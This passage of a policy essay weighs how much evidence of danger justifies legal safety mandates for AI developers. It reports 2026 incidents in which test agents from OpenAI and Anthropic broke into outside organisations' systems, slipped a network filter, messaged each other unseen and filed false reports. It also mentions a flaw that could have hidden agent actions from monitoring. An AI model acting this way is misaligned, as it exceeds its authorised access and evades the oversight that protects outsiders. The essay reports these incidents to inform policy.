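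### Benefits the developer does not collect

A developer ignores benefits it cannot charge for, just as it ignores harm it does not pay for. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated innovators' share of the value of innovation by comparing productivity growth with profits in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. He found that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gains at first, but this share shrank by roughly a fifth each year as others copied them and prices fell. Over the life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit.

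Suppose an AI system produces $100 billion of benefits and its developer keeps $2.2 billion. Customers gain $57.8 billion more than they pay. The other $40 billion goes to outsiders, for example people who never use the system but whose medicines become cheaper because of it. The system also does outsiders an expected $30 billion of harm. The net externality is

benefits to outsiders − expected harm to outsiders = $40 billion − $30 billion = $10 billion

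The system's externality is positive because its benefits to outsiders exceed the $30 billion in harm, so a ban would make outsiders as a group worse off. A regulator who counted only the harm might ban the system anyway.

The same figures also count against relying on liability. If the developer had to pay for all $30 billion of harm while earning $2.2 billion, it would cancel the system, and society would lose $70 billion overall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) observes that many innovative technologies, including the Covid-19 vaccine and SpaceX's rockets, had waivers that limited lawsuits. This does not prove the waivers caused the innovation, but full liability, like a ban, can discourage a useful technology.

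Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show whether the externality from a particular AI system is positive. It is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share. It also doesn't separate customers' gains from outsiders' gains. If outsiders gained only $20 billion in the example, the net externality would be minus $10 billion, even though the developer kept 2.2 per cent of the benefit. The people who gain may also not be those at risk.

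A mandate can reduce harm without stopping deployment. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would prevent $20 billion of the expected harm without reducing the benefits. The developer would still make $1.2 billion, so it would deploy, and society would be $19 billion better off than without the safeguard.

The result also depends on how long the safeguard delays the benefits. If the $100 billion arrives evenly over ten years and each year of delay loses $10 billion, a 90-day wait costs about $2.5 billion and the safeguard is still worth having. A delay of more than about 23 months would cost more than the safeguard saves. Sacks says American regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft. If approving an AI model took that long, the lost benefits could easily exceed the harm prevented. A few weeks of testing would cost far less.

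### The risks of precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the precautionary principle, which in its strong form holds that governments should restrict an activity that might be dangerous even without proof that it is. He argued that the principle rules out every option, because each one carries some risk. A government that refuses to build nuclear power stations may avoid a nuclear accident but burn more coal, whose smoke also kills people. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

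AI involves similar trade-offs. Blocking the public release of a model that finds software flaws may stop a criminal from using it to attack a hospital, but it may also stop the hospital's engineers from finding the flaws first. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) argues that when no one knows the probabilities, governments should compare the worst that could happen if a system is released with the worst that could happen if it is not, including the benefits people would lose. It says governments should block a release only when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. The paper also points out that managing a harm requires being able to define it, detect it and find a measure that reliably reduces it at a reasonable cost.

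In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that the law should generally let people try new technologies and deal with problems as they arise, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on people who want a restriction rather than on the inventor.

Neither Sunstein nor Thierer rules out every mandate. Sunstein wanted governments to take special care over potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided they also considered the costs and new dangers of the precautions. Thierer makes an exception when there is a compelling case that serious harm will result, but he does not say how strong that case must be. Dealing with problems as they arise also works badly when nobody can reverse a release.

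Requiring a test may even help people learn. Huang has called the choice between innovation and safety a false one, and Herbosch (2026), in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, similarly objects to treating them as alternatives in law. Huang concludes that companies can manage without new rules, but his point equally supports the view that a good rule need not stop innovation.

### Making society harder to harm

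The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call these technologies "normal" even though electricity and the internet transformed society. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They also argue that whether a use of AI is safe depends heavily on its setting. A model asked to write a persuasive email may lack the information to distinguish a shopkeeper from a fraudster. An email filter can check the sender's address and the links, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment, so those defences may work better than making the model refuse.

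*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by AI as Normal Technology before the attack on Hugging Face, applies this reasoning to mandates. It says that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to predicted rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. All three conditions apply to an emergency order banning a model that criminals might misuse, but none applies to a statute requiring companies to report accidents that their own agents have caused.

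They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To hold back a capability for longer, a government would have to restrict more and more models, including those that developers publish for anyone to download. They would rather use the time to make society more resilient, for example by repairing vulnerable software.

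Resilience also has limits. A city can repair its hospitals' computers in a few months, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine may take longer. Much of the protection is a public good, so governments may have to pay for it, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to do so. Resilience and restrictions on models can also complement each other. The two researchers accept that testing models before deployment, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

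Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions or attacked outside services. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* looks for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers. It concludes that companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policy should make this clear. This conclusion is consistent with their objection to burdening people who are not responsible for a harm, because a company that runs its own agents is responsible for them. It also goes further than Huang's advice to apply existing laws, since a court may need a new law to determine who is liable when an agent does something nobody asked it to do.

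## How much evidence of danger the state needs before it compels

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that the state may compel a developer to take precautions if its systems gravely endanger other people. Thierer and Sacks, for example, both allowed that strong evidence of danger could justify compulsion, and supporters of mandates think such evidence already exists. The two sides disagree about what AI systems have done and could do. Even people who agreed about that could disagree about how sure a legislature must be before it acts.

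### What has happened to outsiders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It published this on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took limited private data and also got into an application run by a customer of another company, Modal.

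Neither company's account gives the cost of the breach. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a guide to the insurance questions by the law firm Stewarts, mentions the costs of responding to an attack and restoring data, as well as lost business and third-party claims. Hugging Face bore at least the cost of responding, because it rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and had staff working around the clock.

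OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not notify the organisations until late July, and neither of the first two it reached had noticed anything. The known incidents are therefore a minimum, since victims cannot report break-ins they have not noticed.

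The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The most serious action targeted a publicly used software project, where a human reviewer rejected the agent's malicious contribution. AISI found no real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

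Other incidents are less certain or less serious. In May an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of shared software, to temporarily stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI is investigating. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and 20 visa applications to the State Department, which did not process the applications because they were incomplete. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the company's view that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic said that its wider search had so far found nothing as severe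 as the three break-ins.

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) adds that most are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what the companies count as an incident, since the term might cover both an agent that invents a figure in a report and one that breaks into a company.

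### How much the incidents prove

Hugging Face reported a break-in to the police and the public days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were, but that is hard to reconcile with this order of events.

A better objection is that the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three other organisations all happened during tests, as did AISI's incident. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic had incorrectly told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public products would have blocked what the models did. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and said it could not estimate how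 likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The rate of nine runs out of 43 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers when customers use it.

But the outsiders were real, and it makes no difference to them whether the agent that broke in was a product or a test. Because the incidents happened during tests, requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented them. They are better evidence for rules about how companies contain and monitor their tests. They also show that mandatory testing can put outsiders at risk, since one of the organisations whose tests went wrong was a government institute.

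The agents' narrow aims probably limited the damage. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is somewhat reassuring about the incident but less so about the capability, because someone who did want to break things could direct a similar agent.

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies whose models did the damage. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had started communicating without authorisation in May.

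### What has not happened

No known AI incident has caused a loss close to what lawmakers call catastrophic. California's SB 53 sets that level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Сизов reports similar figures in a bill Anthropic has proposed to Congress. Hugging Face lost some private data and a great deal of staff time. Even if its costs had reached a hypothetical $10 million, they would have been 1 per cent of the $1 billion threshold.

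The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is unlikely. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one for all four would have been 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The record so far makes very high risks less plausible, but it is barely enough to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, and those two risks call for very different policies. The record also includes earlier models that could do much less than those of 2026.

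### Whether models help people make biological weapons

The strongest justification for a strict mandate would be the danger that a model might help someone cause an epidemic. The best experiment on this so far found no clear effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks similar to some steps in producing a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

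Those percentages are four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about small improvements, and it did not test whether AI helps people who already have training.

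Developers' later assessments concern stronger models and more capable users. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This assessment does not contradict the trial, because a model that is useless to a novice could still help a laboratory with trained staff. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders cannot check its judgement as they could check a published experiment. No comparable trial of a 2026 model appears to have been published.

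### What 272 experts expected

When direct evidence is scarce, governments often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, before the break-ins. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world.

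If companies and governments took no additional precautions, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks it was 21 per cent, falling to 12 per cent with "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. Saeri and colleagues argue that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and precautions would probably be mandatory.

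That conclusion depends on the estimates being roughly right, and there are reasons to doubt them. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. People who choose to study a danger tend to worry about it more than others do. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. The panelists mostly agreed that AI would do substantial harm but disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most for a strict mandate.

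Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for an event that kills about 800 million people. Some of the gap therefore comes from the difference in definitions, though how much is unknown.

The broad definition of catastrophe also makes it hard to work out what the precautions are worth. Reducing the chance from 21 to 12 per cent is worth $9 billion over five years if the catastrophe is a $100 billion loss. If it is a million deaths, valued at $10 million each, the same reduction is worth $900 billion. Two experts could give the same probability while thinking of disasters that differ a hundredfold in size. The survey did not cover which precautions would work or what they would cost.

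### Significant risk

American law offers one answer to how much proof the state needs. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that since no level of exposure was known to be safe, employers should reduce it as far as feasible. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, in what became known as the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that exposure at the existing level posed a significant risk.

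Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in the millionfold range between them. He said that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, but it had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed.

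This standard does not require the harm itself to be more likely than not. If a regulator could show that a model probably created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a deadly epidemic, it could argue that the risk was significant.

The evidence of break-ins would probably pass such a test, since agents from two companies have already broken into other organisations' systems. The evidence about epidemics is less likely to pass, because a court would have one trial with no clear effect, a developer's cautious judgement and a panel of experts who disagreed. Stevens's examples also concern the danger to one person, so a court that followed them might overlook a risk that was tiny for each person but likely to kill many in total.

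Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the decision would stop OSHA from acting on dangers that science could not yet measure. OSHA eventually set the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, using a more thorough estimate of the risk. Developers would release many generations of AI models during a similar delay. But the decision interpreted one statute, and Congress could require more or less evidence in a law about AI.

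### Precaution

The precautionary principle requires less proof than the Benzene decision did, and some versions are milder than the strong one Sunstein criticised. The mildest is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not specify which measures to take. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

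European courts have tried to set a minimum for the evidence required. In the late 1990s the European Union banned farmers from using the antibiotic virginiamycin to make animals grow faster, because this use might make bacterial infections in people harder to treat. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued, arguing that no one had proved this. In 2002 an EU court upheld the ban. It said authorities could act before the science was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, so they needed some scientific evidence that the danger was real.

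Under the mild version, there is already enough evidence to require companies to contain their agents and report break-ins, because the danger has become real and these measures cost little compared with stopping development. The version that puts the burden of proof on the developer is much harder to satisfy. Showing that a model refused 10,000 dangerous requests doesn't prove that it will refuse every one that anyone might think of. If the law demanded that proof, no one could release a general-purpose model, and Sunstein's objection that precautions create their own dangers would fully apply.

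Placing the burden of proof on the developer is easier to defend when it is limited to evidence the developer can produce. A regulator could require the developer to show that it has tested a model for specified dangers and that its safeguards work against known attacks. The developer has the model, the data and the engineers, so it can produce this evidence much more cheaply than anyone else.

### Expected loss

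The economist's standard does not ask whether a danger has been proved, only whether a precaution is worth its price. A measure pays for itself if the yearly chance of the loss is higher than this:

break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (share of the chance removed × size of the loss)

Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss. It breaks even when that chance is 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500 ($200 million ÷ $500 billion). If the true chance is 0.1 per cent, the measure prevents $500 million of expected loss a year and leaves society $300 million better off. If it is 0.01 per cent, the measure prevents only $50 million and leaves society $150 million worse off.

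The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Yearly cost | Share of the chance removed | Size of the loss | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | One half | $1 trillion | 0.04% |
| $200 million | One twentieth | $1 trillion | 0.4% |
| $200 million | One half | $20 billion | 2% |
| $20 billion | One half | $1 trillion | 4% |

A test that costs $200 million can be justified at a probability of harm a hundred times lower than the probability needed to justify a delay that costs $20 billion. People who disagree about whether the evidence justifies regulation often have different safety measures in mind, and each may be right about the measure they are considering.

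If the possible loss is large enough, almost any measure looks worthwhile. At $10 million a life, 800 million deaths would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. Even if the chance of this is only one in 100,000 a year, roughly the lowest of the tournament forecasts spread over ten years, the expected loss is $80 billion a year. A $200 million measure then needs to remove only a quarter of 1 per cent of the danger to be worth its cost. Its supporters could easily claim that it does, and nobody could check. An opponent could just as easily claim that it adds that much danger, for example by helping a careless rival to catch up.

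This standard still needs evidence, but much of it has to be about how well the required safeguard works. A regulator may never be able to measure the chance of an epidemic, but it can test how often a safeguard stops a simulated attacker.

### When nobody knows the probability

An official who is unsure of the probability should average the plausible values, weighted by her confidence in each, rather than rely on her best guess alone. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the yearly chance of the $1 trillion loss is one in 100,000, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is as high as 1 per cent. Her best guess is one-fortieth of the break-even chance. But the weighted average is about 0.1 per cent, which is above break-even, so the possibility that her best guess is wrong makes the measure worth having.

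Critics can reply that her 10 per cent is just another guess. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by looking for measures cheap enough to be justified across the whole plausible range of probabilities. If estimates of the yearly chance run from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the $200 million measure is worthwhile at the top of the range but not at the bottom. A $50 million version that worked equally well would break even at 0.01 per cent and be worthwhile at any higher estimate.

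The case for acting early is stronger when the harm is irreversible. After most accidents, a legislature can learn what went wrong and tighten the rules, which is how many safety laws came about. It cannot do this after human extinction, and rules tightened after an epidemic that killed millions would come too late for the victims. Waiting for a disaster before requiring safety measures therefore works reasonably well for hacked databases but very badly for the worst dangers.

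Opponents of mandates can also appeal to the value of waiting, because a legislature that waits for better evidence may avoid a useless law. Whether it should wait depends on how easily it can repeal the law. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss is 1 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that there is no risk at all. In a year's time everyone will know which is true. The $200 million measure would again halve any risk. These are its expected net benefits over ten years:

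- $3 billion if the legislature adopts it now and never repeals it
- $4.3 billion if the legislature waits a year and adopts it only if the danger is real
- $4.6 billion if the legislature adopts it now and repeals it if there is no danger.

Waiting is better than a permanent law but worse than a temporary one. The fear that useless rules never go away, perhaps because established companies benefit from them, is a good reason to insist that a mandate expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it, but a weaker reason to oppose the mandate altogether.

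The example also depends on the truth coming out whatever the legislature does. With AI, companies hold much of the evidence. If they do not have to report incidents or test for specified dangers, a legislature may learn little by waiting a year. Duties to report and test need less prior evidence than other mandates because part of their purpose is to supply evidence.

### What would change people's minds

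People who doubt the danger should take it more seriously if a larger trial found that novices with a 2026 model did much better at laboratory work than novices without one. A break-in by an ordinary product with its safeguards switched on would also be stronger evidence than another accident in a test, because doubters could no longer object that the testers had created the danger. An incident with much larger losses would be stronger evidence too, such as one that shut down a hospital or cost its victims hundreds of millions of dollars.

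People who favour strict mandates should become less confident if several large trials of the newest models found no benefit to would-be attackers, including trained ones. They should also reconsider if outside investigators examined the tens of thousands of unpublished incidents and found nearly all of them trivial, or if break-ins became rarer as models became more capable. In Anthropic's own review, the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. That is a hint of such a trend, but it was a single run, and the model had already broken in. More such tests, properly contained, would show whether newer models reliably stop when they conclude that a target is real.

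Evidence that a safety measure does not work should matter to both sides. If attackers easily got around a required safeguard, its supporters could no longer claim that it halved the risk, however dangerous the models were.

Another year without a catastrophe should change few people's estimates of the risk. Ruling out a one-in-2,500 yearly chance of catastrophe with 95 per cent confidence would take about 7,500 years without one, and the models in use would have to stay the same throughout.

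## Whether developers protect outsiders without compulsion

A law that requires care adds nothing if developers would take the same care anyway. They might, because customers leave careless companies, public failures are embarrassing, or the people in charge do not want to hurt anyone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons without a legal order, which is some evidence that these pressures work.

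These pressures may need to be very strong. In the economic case, the $40 million safeguard was worth buying only for a developer that expected to bear at least $8 billion of a $20 billion loss. If courts would make the developer pay $2 billion, the prospect of losing another $6 billion in customers, staff and investment would be enough to justify the safeguard. But people can punish a company only for accidents they hear about. If half of such accidents stayed secret, each one that became public would have to cost the developer $16 billion.

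### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused some model development after the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It continued working on customer products. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

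OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, or $15 million every three hours or so. The delay to OpenAI's research may have cost far more than the computing.

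The repairs also show gaps in OpenAI's earlier precautions. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. Its agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board for months without its employees knowing. OpenAI could have paid for wider monitoring in June, but it did so only after its agents had broken into another company.

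A separate slowdown in August is better evidence of voluntary care, because the model involved had not harmed anyone. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, against 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI followed the framework, but it had also written the framework and decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient.

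On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days by its own count, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The escape did no known damage. But OpenAI announced the wider pause only hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

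OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. That made everyone who runs software built on Brotli safer, which is a small public good. Outsiders have less evidence about OpenAI's own defences. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

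In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may have cost OpenAI more than a two-week pause, since it had already paid to develop the model and lost whatever customers would have spent on it.

### Anthropic's pause and its weaker promise

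Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Fortune (2026) described this as a temporary pause in some AI training. Anthropic acted after discovering that its models had broken into three organisations, so this response too followed harm. The company did more later in the autumn, when it held back new releases while Google released four frontier models, and it probably lost customers as a result.

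Earlier in the year, however, Anthropic had weakened its main promise to pause. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to stop development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for the danger its models posed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

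Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. If its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is the collective-action argument, which Anthropic had previously tried to resist. Outsiders most need a promise to pause when rivals are close behind, because a developer is then most tempted to cut corners, but the new policy withdraws the promise in that situation.

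Anthropic still paused some training six months after it weakened its promise. But a developer does not need much of a lead over its competitors to stop part of its work for a few weeks. The old promise covered a halt that might have lasted until the company found adequate safeguards, and nothing in the events of 2026 shows a developer accepting such an open-ended halt.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation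 runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, it emailed an inbox that the agency running the site keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

The damage was slight. The agent read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

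The delay matters more than the damage. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking is reasonable, since a false alarm would waste an agency's time, but the agency could have fixed the weakness while OpenAI checked. OpenAI's security team already knew about the Medicare breach on 18 August, when the company publicly described its new safeguards and the importance of being transparent about them. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit like California's on 27 August, although it is doubtful that either law covers so small an incident.

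Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. In that case the breach would not have hurt the company's reputation, because customers and voters cannot punish a failure they don't know about. A developer's concern for its reputation therefore protects outsiders only to the extent that the developer or someone else reveals its failures.

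The case also offers some evidence that developers take care voluntarily. OpenAI is searching its old records without having been ordered to, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A company that cared only about appearances might not have looked. Australia's own systems failed to notice the intrusion, which the government is investigating, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A duty on OpenAI would not fix those systems, but a reporting duty would have removed the company's discretion over when to send the email. The Australian government is considering such a duty, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome it.

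### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

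A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so the scores reflect whether companies publish proof of compliance as well as whether they comply. Outsiders deciding whether to trust a company can rely only on that proof. A high score doesn't guarantee safety either, since the top-scoring company's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks for managing catastrophic risks that twelve companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Much of the shortfall is therefore in measures that at least one competitor had already promised, which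 makes it harder to argue that they are impractical. However, the criteria come from industries with much longer safety records, and a company may do more than it writes down.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. A team inside the company checks those controls, an independent outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. It leaves open making the measures law later.

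In December the White House set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January.

The accord is still voluntary in law. A company that has no auditor on New Year's Day will pay no fine and can keep deploying its models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president himself called the approach corporate "self-policing". Refusing would be awkward in practice, because the six companies have made a public promise to a president whose officials control chip exports and who, in June, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two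 of its models. A company might comply for fear of what else those officials could do. But that fear lasts only as long as the president cares about the promise, and Trump has also said the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes".

The auditor deadline is also easy to meet without making anyone safer. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet the deadline with an auditor who spent two days reading its policies instead of three months trying to break its safeguards. Developers outside the six have made no commitments under the accord.

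### Restraint under pressure

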